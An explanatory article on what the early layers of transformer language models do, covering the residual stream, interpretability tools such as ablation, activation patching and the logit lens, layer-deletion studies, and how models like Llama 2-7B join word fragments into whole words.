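# What the first layers of a language model contribute to understanding text

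## How a transformer builds up its representation of text

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every word or word fragment that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies by running such a network once for each new word or fragment. The network contains a stack of layers that share one design but have different learned weights. Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta that researchers often study, has 32 layers, and OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96. The early layers are roughly the first tenth to third of the stack. They act long before the model makes a prediction, so it is easy to misjudge what a measurement there proves. Most of the vocabulary for such measurements comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow.

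### From tokens to a running sum

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains language models to people with no background in machine learning using the phrase "The Colosseum is in", which a good model continues with "Rome". A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, so the four-word phrase becomes seven tokens. Nothing in the input indicates that the four fragments together name one building.

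Next, the model looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table. In Llama 2-7B, each vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. At this point, the vector for "in" is the same in every sentence that contains it. Some models add a second vector that encodes the token's position, while others incorporate position later, when they compute attention.

Each layer then has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron, the feed-forward part) transforms the vector at one position without any access to the others. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on, and the running total at a position is the residual stream, a term that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put at the centre of their account. For Llama 2-7B, numbering the layers from 1, the final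 state at a position is

x₃₂ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₃₂ + m₃₂)

where x₀ is the embedding, a₁ is the output of the first layer's attention and m₁ the output of its MLP. The plus signs can mislead. The outputs add up, but each one depends on everything before it: m₁ is a function of x₀ + a₁, and a₂ is a function of x₀ + a₁ + m₁. (A few models, GPT-J among them, run a layer's attention and MLP side by side.) An early output can therefore matter in two ways, by staying in the sum to the end or by changing what later layers compute.

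Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by writing the negative of what an earlier component wrote, which they call memory management.

At the end comes the unembedding, a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the final state with a token's column is that token's logit, its raw score, and a further step turns all the logits into probabilities. Because the final state is a sum, the logit is one too. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the formula, which for "Rome", with u as its column, reads

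logit(Rome) = u·x₀ + u·a₁ + u·m₁ + … + u·a₃₂ + u·m₃₂

Most models also rescale the vector just before the unembedding, so the split is exact only once one holds that scale fixed.

The first term shows what a model could do with no layers. It links the current token directly to the next one, so at best it can capture which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". For the Colosseum sentence, it would predict whatever most often comes after "in", so any preference for Rome over Paris has to come from the layers.

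### What attention moves and what the MLP computes

Attention is the only route from one position to another. A layer has several attention heads (32 in Llama 2-7B), which run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. A head multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices, and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that position. To update position i, it takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at every permitted position. That gives one attention score per position. A softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, converts the scores into weights A. The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the total by a fourth matrix O, and adds the result to the stream at i:

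head output at i = O(Aᵢ₁v₁ + Aᵢ₂v₂ + … + Aᵢᵢvᵢ)

Queries and keys determine which positions an attention head copies information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it copies. These two functions are separable, so researchers can study either one alone.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, worked out what queries and keys contain for some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They describe the stream in terms of features, which are directions that each correspond to a recognisable property of the text. In a passage that mentions an "Aunt Sally", heads at "Sally" match a "first name" feature on the query side with a "title before a name" feature on the key side. The heads therefore attend to "Aunt" and write into the stream at "Sally" that the preceding token was "Aunt".

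A high score does not guarantee a high weight, because the weights across all positions must sum to 1. If two positions score 3 and 1, the softmax gives them weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If another position also scores 3, the first position's weight drops to about 0.47, even though its score is unchanged. Kamath and colleagues count this among the limits of their method, which explains the scores but leaves a researcher to find the other important positions by hand. Rotary embeddings, a common scheme that alters queries and keys according to their positions, add a further complication because they make the scores depend on information absent from the stream.

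The formula above stops at position i because a causal mask sets the weight on every later position to zero. During training the model predicts the next token at every position at once, and access to later positions would reveal the tokens it has to predict. As a result, the vector at "The" is the same whatever follows it. The vector at the first fragment of "Colosseum" cannot contain information from the other three, so a representation of the whole word can form only at the last fragment or later. As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, only the final position has access to the entire input.

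The MLP processes the information that attention has gathered. It consists of neurons. In the simplest design, each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights, sets negative results to zero, and adds its output vector, multiplied by the result, to the stream. Llama and most other recent models use gated neurons, which scale this result by a second dot product of the stream with another set of input weights. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) accordingly describes a neuron by the directions it detects and the direction it writes.

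An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. Because all these neurons have to share the same dimensions, we should not expect to be able to interpret the stream's vector one number at a time.

### Four tools

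Researchers rely on a handful of instruments to get at what a component does. Two change the computation and watch the result.

Ablation removes a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and measures how the model's behaviour changes. It can show that the behaviour depends on the component but not what the component computes, and the size of the effect is at best a rough guide to the component's importance. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that later components can partly make up for a missing attention head, by an amount that varies with the input. Kamath and colleagues ran into this with Haiku. They had to intervene on about 3 to 10% of all heads to change its answer, but needed fewer than half as many once they froze the attention of the rest. Ablation can also overstate a component's importance. In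 zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song region stops the singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage to that region recover. Hu and colleagues attribute the sudden effect to disruption of other circuits downstream.

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. Lincroft and colleagues run a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome". They then rerun the target prompt, replacing the state at one layer and position with the corresponding state from the source run. If the output moves to "Paris", that state was sufficient, in that context, to carry the difference between the prompts. If nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere. One patch is little evidence about other prompts, so researchers repeat the test across layers, positions and many prompt pairs.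 The results can also depend on which contrasting prompt and measure of success they choose.

The other two tools translate internal vectors into tokens without changing the model's run. Direct logit attribution applies the unembedding to one component's output, which amounts to picking a single term out of the logit sum. It shows how much that component directly adds to or subtracts from a token's score. It misses the component's effects through later layers, which is a serious gap for early layers in particular. For example, a head in layer 2 might write a vector that barely affects any logit, and a head in layer 3 might use that vector to find the right position. The attribution for the first head would be close to zero. Cancellation can also make the attribution misleading. If an early head adds 2.0 to the logit for "Rome" and a later MLP subtracts 1.8, the head's attribution is still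 2.0, though only 0.2 of it remains in the output.

The logit lens applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. In Lincroft and colleagues' workshop for philosophy graduate students, one participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The lens can therefore reveal a candidate that never reaches the output. It cannot show whether the model used that candidate, and it can miss information that does not resemble a next token.

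In some models, the logit lens hardly works in the early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives the example of GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the lens produces nothing interpretable before layer 21 of 32. Intermediate layers may not store information in the format that the final matrix decodes, so a blank readout at layer 3 is weak evidence that the layer contains nothing. The tuned lens and the more recent Jacobian lens therefore convert the state before decoding it.

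### Present, used and visible

Information can be present in a layer's state, used by the model, or visible in the output, and claims about what a layer "knows" usually mix these up. Information is present if a probe, a small classifier trained on such states, can decode it. The model uses it if removing or changing it alters the model's behaviour. It is visible in the output if the unembedding carries it into the logits.

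In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) distinguished between information that a probe can decode and information that the model uses, on a task where they knew the right answer. They trained tiny models, with two layers and one head per layer, on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the last one still open. A probe could decode the number of open brackets at each point from the residual stream; on the harder versions of the task, its estimates correlated with the truth at about 0.67. Deleting the directions that the probe relied on did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random connection.

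That looks like a clear case of information that is present but unused. However, when Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the queries and keys, they found that the same directions help compute where attention goes. A null result from one intervention therefore doesn't establish that the model leaves the information unused, because a different intervention may show an effect.

The gap also appears in models of ordinary size. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether directions that encode a concept's broader category also control the model's word predictions. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the directions decoded the category and controlled the predictions fairly well. In Qwen3 14B, they often decoded the category reasonably well but had only weak control over the predictions.

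Visibility comes in degrees, because a reader can look at all the logits or only at the winning token. Suppose a model has to choose between two answers and gives them logits of 5 and 1 in one situation, 5 and 2 in another. It picks the first answer both times, yet the second logit tells the situations apart perfectly. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses a counterexample of this kind and states the general rule as an inequality. Let Z be the fact of interest, R the final state, S the candidate logits and T the top-scoring candidate, and let H(Z | R) be the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows R. Then

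H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | T)

Each step towards the output can lose information about the text but cannot add any, so a model may give a wrong answer even when an earlier state contains the right one. A probe's failure to find information does not prove that it is absent either, because the data processing inequality describes an ideal decoder, and a real probe may perform worse.

A model can also rely on a head whose contribution doesn't show up directly in the output. For example, a head that marks "Colosseum" as a single word may be essential for the answer "Rome" while adding nothing directly to the logit for any city.

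### When a representation has stabilised

Researchers often say that a representation stabilises at some depth, meaning that later layers change it little. They measure this in different ways, which may give different results.

One approach is to find the layer at which the prediction stops changing. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) defines the saturation layer as the layer after which the logit lens gives the same top token through the final layer. Lower-ranked tokens have their own saturation layers. In one example, the top token, "toy", is fixed at layer 44, the second, "ball", at layer 45, and the third, "ribbon", at layer 46. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) instead uses the whole probability distribution and defines settling depth as the first layer whose distribution comes within a fixed threshold of the final one. Even these two measures can disagree. For example, if two nearly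 tied tokens swap places in the last layer, the top token saturates late although the distribution has hardly changed.

Another approach is to find where the vector itself stops changing, without looking at predictions. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) measures the angle between the states of successive layers, and the angle between each state and the final one. A small angle can still mean a large effect on the prediction. For example, a layer that adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to a state of length 100 turns the state by only about 3 degrees. If the added vector lies along the difference between two tokens' unembedding columns, it can still reverse which token is ranked higher.

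Another method is to compare the vector with a reference. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) take words that Llama 2-7B normally receives as one token, such as "table", and feed them in as two fragments, "ta" and "ble". Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the state on the last fragment and the state of the intact word. A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. They read both states in the second-to-last layer because the final layer reshapes the residual stream for next-token prediction.

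These measures can give different depths for the same position in the same model. The state on the last fragment of "table" might contain everything needed to identify the word after a few layers, while the prediction of the next token doesn't settle until near the last layer because it depends on the rest of the sentence. A claim that a representation has "stabilised by layer 5" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

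### Why layer numbers do not transfer

A layer number also means little without the model's total number of layers. Layer 24 is 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, but 71% of the way through Ministral-3-8B, which has 34.

Converting layer numbers to percentages of a model's depth makes models easier to compare, but only partly solves the problem. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open models and checked which texts produced the most similar states at each layer. Models from different companies went through a similar progression. For one sample text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten nearest neighbours, while layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none. But layer 10 is 31% of the way through Llama's 32 layers, and layer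 20 is 48% of the way through Gemma's 42. Wolfram and Schein describe the progression as stretched and squeezed to fit each architecture, so matching layers by percentage gives only a first guess at which ones do the same job.

Papers also differ in where they start counting layers. Wolfram and Schein number layers from 1, while Busigin and Pinter number them from 0. The state that enters Busigin and Pinter's Layer 0 is the bare token embedding, and the state that leaves it already includes the output of one complete layer. Their Layer 1 is therefore the model's second layer, and their layer 30 of 32 is the thirty-first. An error of one hardly matters near the top of the stack, but at the bottom it confuses the first layer, whose attention reads only raw embeddings, with the second, whose input already includes information from other positions.

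## Removing and reordering layers to see what the first ones do

A model still runs when a researcher removes one layer or swaps two neighbouring layers, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Neither change requires retraining, so both are easy first tests of how much the later layers depend on the early ones.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that delete individual layers or swap adjacent ones. In a five-layer stack, deleting layer 3 leaves 1-2-4-5, and swapping it with layer 4 gives 1-2-4-3-5. The study covers 16 open models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. The main deletion and swapping results come from the four GPT-2 and four Pythia models.

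### The damage at each depth

Lad and colleagues compared each altered model with the intact one on a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of varied text. One measure was the share of positions where both versions ranked the same token first. Another was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares whole probability distributions. In its usual form, with P for the intact model and Q for the altered one, it is

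KL(P, Q) = Σ P(token) · log(P(token) / Q(token))

summed over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it picks up damage that the top token hides. If the intact model gives "Rome" 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, both still choose "Rome", but the divergence is about 0.23.

The models kept 72 to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy after a layer was deleted or swapped. That range evidently leaves out the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined the predictions of every model, whatever its size or family. The ruined models spread their probability thinly over many tokens rather than getting stuck on one. Changes to the last layers also did more damage than changes to the middle ones, though less consistently. Swapping the last two layers ruined the predictions of some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept theirs. Scores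 on three benchmarks showed a similar pattern across layers.

In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting. Lad and colleagues think this suggests that the order of some neighbouring layers doesn't matter, though they want more experiments before relying on it. In GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and Pythia 1.4B (24 layers), they also found that a layer moved by one place mostly kept writing similar content into the residual stream.

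*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reported an even sharper contrast a year earlier. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other single layer raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, almost imperceptibly. The most dramatic evidence therefore concerns one layer, and it would be a stretch to extend it to the first third of the layers.

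### Four proposed stages

From the damage curve and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that transformers process text in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed work | Measurements behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Severe damage at the first layer; early attention that favours nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features for meaning in context | Probes for word sense do best near the middle, while the logit lens still gives uncertain predictions |
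| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | From about the midpoint, logit-lens predictions grow more certain and neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and unlikely candidates | In the last few layers, neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them, and MLP outputs grow |

The role proposed for each stage is an interpretation of the measurements, and some of these interpretations go further beyond the measurements than others. An intervention supports the role proposed for residual sharpening. Lad and colleagues took blocks of five layers and ran each layer twice in a row. Doing this in the later half of a model made its final predictions more certain, as expected if those layers sharpen the distribution.

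The evidence for feature engineering is weaker. The probes predicted whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Their accuracy peaked in the middle layers, but the plotted values range from roughly 52 to 63%, and guessing would score 50%. As with any probe, high accuracy would show only that the information is present.

Lad and colleagues describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding and place detokenization, the joining of tokens, just after it. If they are right, the collapse that follows deletion of the first layer is not evidence of detokenization. They also describe the first layer as a function of the current token alone, but the architecture does not guarantee this, because first-layer attention can already read the embeddings at earlier positions. Deleting the layer removes both its attention and its MLP, so the experiment cannot show how much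 the loss of each contributes to the collapse.

The attention measurements are more direct evidence about local context. Heads in early layers put more of their weight on the closest tokens, and this tendency weakens in later layers. The measurements don't show whether a head that attends to nearby tokens is joining fragments or performing some other local operation. They also don't show whether later heads attend to tokens further back or just spread their weight over more tokens.

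Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. The NeurIPS version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renames the last stage "residual calibration" and presents a hypothesis instead of the earlier version's framework.

### Tracing which later layers depend on an earlier one

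The damage that removing a layer does to the model's output does not show which later layers relied on it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) introduced a way to measure this reliance, and Hu, Zhou and Zhang applied it to another family of models in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025).

The test starts with a normal run. Let hₗ be the residual stream entering layer l, so that hₗ₊₁ − hₗ is what layer l adds. The researcher then chooses a position in the text and skips an earlier layer s at that position and all positions before it. Everything else runs as usual on the altered stream, which gives new states h̄. At the positions that follow, the relative change in layer l's contribution is

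D(s, l) = ‖(hₗ₊₁ − hₗ) − (h̄ₗ₊₁ − h̄ₗ)‖ / ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. If layer l normally adds a vector of length 10, and its new addition differs from the old one by a vector of length 2, then D is 0.2. Csordás and colleagues kept the largest value they found across prompts and positions. Since layer s still runs normally at the later positions, any effect there must have arrived through attention.

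The test used Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Skipping a layer in the first half of the stack substantially changed what later layers contributed, whereas skipping one in the second half changed it little. The second half still matters, because skipping a late layer in the 70-billion-parameter model considerably changed the prediction at the same position, though it hardly affected predictions at later positions. The late layers seem to work mostly on the current prediction, and the early ones supply information that later positions use.

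Hu, Zhou and Zhang found the same decline in Qwen 2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers, both in ordinary models and in versions trained to reason at length before answering. Strong influence from the early layers is common in these models, but Qwen 3 32B, which also has 64 layers, is an exception. Until around layer 40, its layers appear to gather information without building on one another's results from earlier positions.

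### Letting a skip propagate, or subtracting it once

In the test above, the effects of skipping a layer pass through every layer in between, so D combines direct and indirect influence. If layer 2 uses a feature written by layer 1, and layer 3 uses only what layer 2 wrote, then skipping layer 1 changes layer 2's output, which changes layer 3's. D(1, 3) may therefore be large even though layer 3 uses nothing that layer 1 wrote.

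To isolate direct influence, the researcher completes a normal run and computes what layer s added, cₛ = hₛ₊₁ − hₛ. That contribution is then subtracted from the input of a single later layer:

h̃ₗ = hₗ − cₛ

Only layer l runs again, on this modified input, and its new contribution is compared with its old one as before. In the three-layer example, layer 3 still receives layer 2's normal output, so its contribution should not change (ignoring the rescaling that most models apply to a layer's input).

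The choice matters most for early layers, because they have the most layers above them to carry their influence indirectly. An early layer could be essential to a late one and still score close to zero on the subtraction test if intermediate layers have already turned its output into something else.

Subtraction also assumes that the early contribution cₛ is still in the stream. If a layer in between has removed it by writing −cₛ, the input to layer l no longer contains cₛ, and subtracting it introduces a −cₛ that was absent from that input in the normal run. Layer l might react strongly to this vector, and the score would then wrongly suggest that the layer depends on cₛ.

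### Intermediate layers or the whole first half

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used both kinds of test but drew conclusions with a different emphasis. In Qwen3-8B-Base on GSM8K, removing intermediate layers tended to cause the largest disturbances. They report the same broad pattern in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B-IT. In their account, the outer layers, including the first ones, mainly preserve and route information, while the middle layers turn it into more abstract relations.

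This agrees with Csordás and colleagues about the last layers but not about the first ones, which they place in the influential half of the model and the other study places in the less influential margins. A difference between models can't easily explain the disagreement, because both studies include Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

The task doesn't look like the cause either, since both studies rely heavily on GSM8K. Hu, Zhou and Zhang also found that models use a similar share of their depth for everyday sentence completion, grade-school maths and competition maths. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) reports a distinct depth profile when models plan over many turns and use tools, so the two studies' results may not generalise to less similar tasks. But that doesn't explain why they differ on the same benchmark.

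A more likely explanation for the disagreement is that the studies summarise their measurements differently. Csordás and colleagues report the largest disturbance across prompts and positions, while Zhang and colleagues report averages. Suppose one layer disturbs one position in a hundred by 0.9 and the rest by 0.01, and another disturbs every position by 0.3. The first layer's maximum is three times the second's, but its average is only about 0.02, against 0.3 for the second. An early layer that was essential for the occasional word split into fragments, but did nothing elsewhere, would therefore look important in the first study and marginal in the second.

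When Zhang and colleagues skip a layer outright, in an experiment reported in their appendix, they average a later layer's contribution vectors over all positions before comparing them, so changes in opposite directions at different positions can cancel. Their subtraction test avoids this problem because they compare position by position and then average the results.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang used three criteria for the depth at which a model passes from building features to refining its prediction, and their results show that this depth can depend heavily on the definition. One criterion marks the point where layers switch from opposing the existing stream to reinforcing it. The other two use the logit lens, and mark where its distribution comes reasonably close to the final one and where its top five tokens begin to overlap with the final five. For Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, the three criteria gave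 layers 46, 57 and 59 of 64, counted from 0. For a 28-layer reasoning model, the distribution criterion gave layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on competition maths, a difference that reflects the criterion more than the model. Hu, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that the logit-lens criteria are unstable.

I expect most of the disagreement over early layers comes from the difference between reporting maxima and reporting averages, but neither study reports both from the same runs.

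### Damage from unfamiliar inputs

The same objection applies to all of these experiments. During training, layer 2 always received embeddings with layer 1's output added. Without layer 1, it receives bare embeddings, and its output from them goes on to layer 3. This mismatch alone might make the predictions collapse, even if layer 1 only converted embeddings into a format that the other layers can read. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the first layer throws the rest of the network "off distribution".

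The swapping results give the objection some support. When layers 1 and 2 are swapped, both still run, but the predictions collapse much as they do after a deletion. The swap changes the layers' inputs, so that layer 2 receives bare embeddings and layer 1 receives a stream that layer 2 has already altered.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* cites earlier work which found that the first layer is also exceptionally important in ResNets, image-recognition networks with a similar running sum. These networks have no word fragments to join, so the damage from removing a language model's first layer is not by itself evidence of detokenization.

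Unfamiliarity can't be the full explanation, though, because deleting a middle layer also produces inputs that never occurred in training, and the predictions mostly stay the same. The size of the change in the input presumably matters too. In Llama 3.1 70B, the states entering neighbouring layers often have a cosine similarity close to 1, so the layer after a skipped one receives nearly its usual input. The model may therefore tolerate the loss of a middle layer because each one changes the state only slightly, so this tolerance does not prove that any of them does nothing.

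Retraining after the deletion would reduce the mismatch. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* describes removing up to half the layers of some open models, then fine-tuning them a little, with minimal loss on question-answering benchmarks. But it removed blocks chosen for the similarity of their layers, so it doesn't test the first layer. If a model did recover from losing its first layer, the result would be hard to interpret, because that layer might have supplied only a format, or the remaining layers might have learned to do its work.

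Another approach is to train the model with layer dropout, which skips layers at random during training. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) notes that this makes models robust to losing layers later without retraining. If training had sometimes skipped the first layer too, deleting it afterwards would be a fairer test of what it does. However, such training could also teach other layers to do some of the first layer's work, so the model being tested would be somewhat different from one trained without layer dropout.

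Researchers can also replace a state without removing a layer. Csordás and colleagues, and later Hu, Zhou and Zhang, replace the state at one position with the average state for that layer. This keeps the state closer to the normal range, although an average need not resemble the state of any real text. Activation patching avoids that problem because it inserts a state from a real prompt. To test whether early layers join fragments into words, it is useful to compare a word that enters the model as a single token with the same word split into several.

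## Joining word fragments into words

Llama 2-7B receives the word "northeastern" as the four fragments "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*). None of them means north or east, so the model can only get the meaning from the combination. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, called the process of joining fragments de-tokenization. They found neurons in early layers that respond to words such as "Libertarian", which their model received as "Libert" and "arian". Lad and colleagues later made detokenization one of their four stages, but deleting whole layers could not show whether any layer joins fragments. Better evidence comes from the position of a word's last fragment, which is the first position where the model has all the fragments.

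### A whole word at the last fragment

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested whether Llama 2-7B represents real words differently from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words of two to four fragments and made nonwords by shuffling the fragments, keeping each in a typical position, such as "ing" at the end. At each layer, a classifier labelled a sequence as a word or nonword based on the four known examples with the most similar states. On last fragments, its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, improved between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13 of 32. On second-to-last fragments, it reached only 61%. Fragments of an incomplete word often occur together too, so the difference the classifier detects depends on the word being complete.

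They also tried to read the word itself from the state. They split single-token words at random and, using a variant of the logit lens, compared the state on the last fragment with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. By layer 15, the closest embedding was the original word's more than 80% of the time. When they introduced typos instead, the original word was the closest match about 40% of the time.

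Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last fragment's state into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. This technique is called Patchscopes. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. It never produced about 23% of the words, whichever layer the state came from. Kaplan and colleagues use the term "inner lexicon" for the set of words that the model can rebuild.

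The rebuilt states are also useful as inputs. Kaplan and colleagues applied a linear conversion and a short training run that left the rest of the model unchanged, then added the states to the vocabulary as new tokens. This reduced the number of tokens needed to encode three test collections by 10.5 to 14.5% and barely changed the accuracy of next-token predictions.

### Comparing a split word with its intact form

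Busigin and Pinter split words that Llama 2-7B has as single tokens to find out which of the model's components join fragments into words. They measured each split's canonicity, which is how similar the last fragment's state is to the intact word's state after Layer 30 (of 32, counting from 0). Across the 8,933 words in their pool, canonicity was closely related to whether the model made the same prediction as it did for the intact word. The top next token was the same for 78% of the splits in the highest fifth by canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

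How a word is split can greatly affect what the model predicts next. After "sh|own" (canonicity 0.96), the model predicts "in", "on" and "below", much as it does after the intact "shown". After "show|n" (canonicity 0.29), its top prediction is "ights", which would make sense if the "n" had begun the word "nights".

Busigin and Pinter then built two sets of more than 6,000 pairs each, in which one split works and the other fails. In the first set, both words end in the same fragment, as in "po|or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err|or" (0.48). The two runs start from the same embedding at the last position, so any difference there must arrive through attention. In the second set, both words begin with the same fragment, as in "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51). Attention can then copy the same values from the first fragment in both runs, and the difference originates in the last fragment.

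They used activation patching on each pair. For example, they ran "po|or", saved one component's output at the last fragment, and inserted it into a run on "err|or". They then measured how far the final state had moved towards the intact word "poor":

gap closed = (c_patched − c_failed) / (c_successful − c_failed)

The three c values are the similarities to "poor" of "err|or" after the patch, "err|or" before it, and "po|or". A value of 0% means the patch did nothing, and 100% means "err|or" ended up as close to "poor" as "po|or" is. For the attention output of Layer 1, the similarities averaged 0.69, 0.44 and 0.91, so the patch closed 0.25 / 0.47, or 53%, of the gap.

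### Attention carries a signal and the MLP uses it

No other single component closed as much of the gap in pairs that share their last fragment. Patches before Layer 1, the model's second layer, had no effect. The first layer's attention has access to the neighbouring embedding, but in Llama 2-7B it seems to transfer nothing that matters for this task.

In pairs that share their first fragment, the same attention patch closed only 1% of the gap. The patch had little to transfer because the attention outputs in the two runs were already nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Replacing the output of the Layer 1 MLP closed 53% of the gap. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention first brings in a signal that depends on the first fragment, and the MLP then combines that signal with the last fragment.

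The evidence for the first stage is stronger than the evidence for the second. The MLP's output for "fo|lder" depends on both "lder" and the signal from "fo", so inserting it into the run on "fo|od" could move the state towards "folder" just by adding information about "lder". Inserting an MLP output from an unrelated word closed only 12% of the gap, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because an unrelated word usually has a different last fragment too. A better control would use a word that ends in "lder" but begins differently.

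The pairs that share a last fragment give cleaner evidence for the second stage, because their MLP outputs can differ only through what attention has brought in. For these pairs, the most effective MLP patch, at Layer 2, closed 28% of the gap.

Most of the attention effect comes from three of Layer 1's 32 heads. Head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap and heads 24 and 28 together close 7%, but all three together close 39%. The effect depends on the value vectors that these heads copy from the first fragment. Replacing their queries, keys or attention patterns makes almost no difference, which suggests that the heads attend to the first fragment in both runs but copy different content from it.

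The vectors that these heads write are still far from the intact word's embedding, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.053. For comparison, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value. Busigin and Pinter describe the signal as a nudge towards the word.

The second layer's attention also reads the preceding token in ordinary text, so the patch might have a large effect on any two tokens. As a control, Busigin and Pinter built 1,000 two-word phrases and tried the patch on pairs that share their second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". The patch closed 6.2% of the gap for these phrases, compared with 50.8% for split words. Both figures come from comparing each state with the source run's own final state, because "the cat" has no single-token form. The eightfold difference may be somewhat inflated, because they had chosen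 the split words for a large contrast between success and failure and could not choose the phrases that way.

The patches also change what the model predicts. With the attention patch, the failing split's top next token matched that of the successful word 27.6% of the time, up from 3.5%. The successful split's top next token matched it 60.4% of the time.

### How attention finds the other fragment

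For a head to copy from the right place, the last fragment's query has to match the first fragment's key. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found that some heads have this match built into their weights. They studied the first layer of GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. The input there is just a token embedding e plus a learned position vector p, divided by a scaling factor σ. Leaving out a constant, the attention score from position i to position j is

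s = (eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ) + b (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ / σⱼ

where W and b combine the head's query and key weights. Multiplying this out gives six terms. The term that contains eᵢ and eⱼ measures how strongly one token attracts attention from another because of what the two tokens are. It can be worked out for any pair of tokens without running the model.

Kamoda and colleagues calculated this term for the fragment "iens" against all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7 (counting from 0), "sap" ranked first, as in "sapiens", and "Al" second, as in "Aliens". The same head links "Jackson" to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so it also matches whole words that form names.

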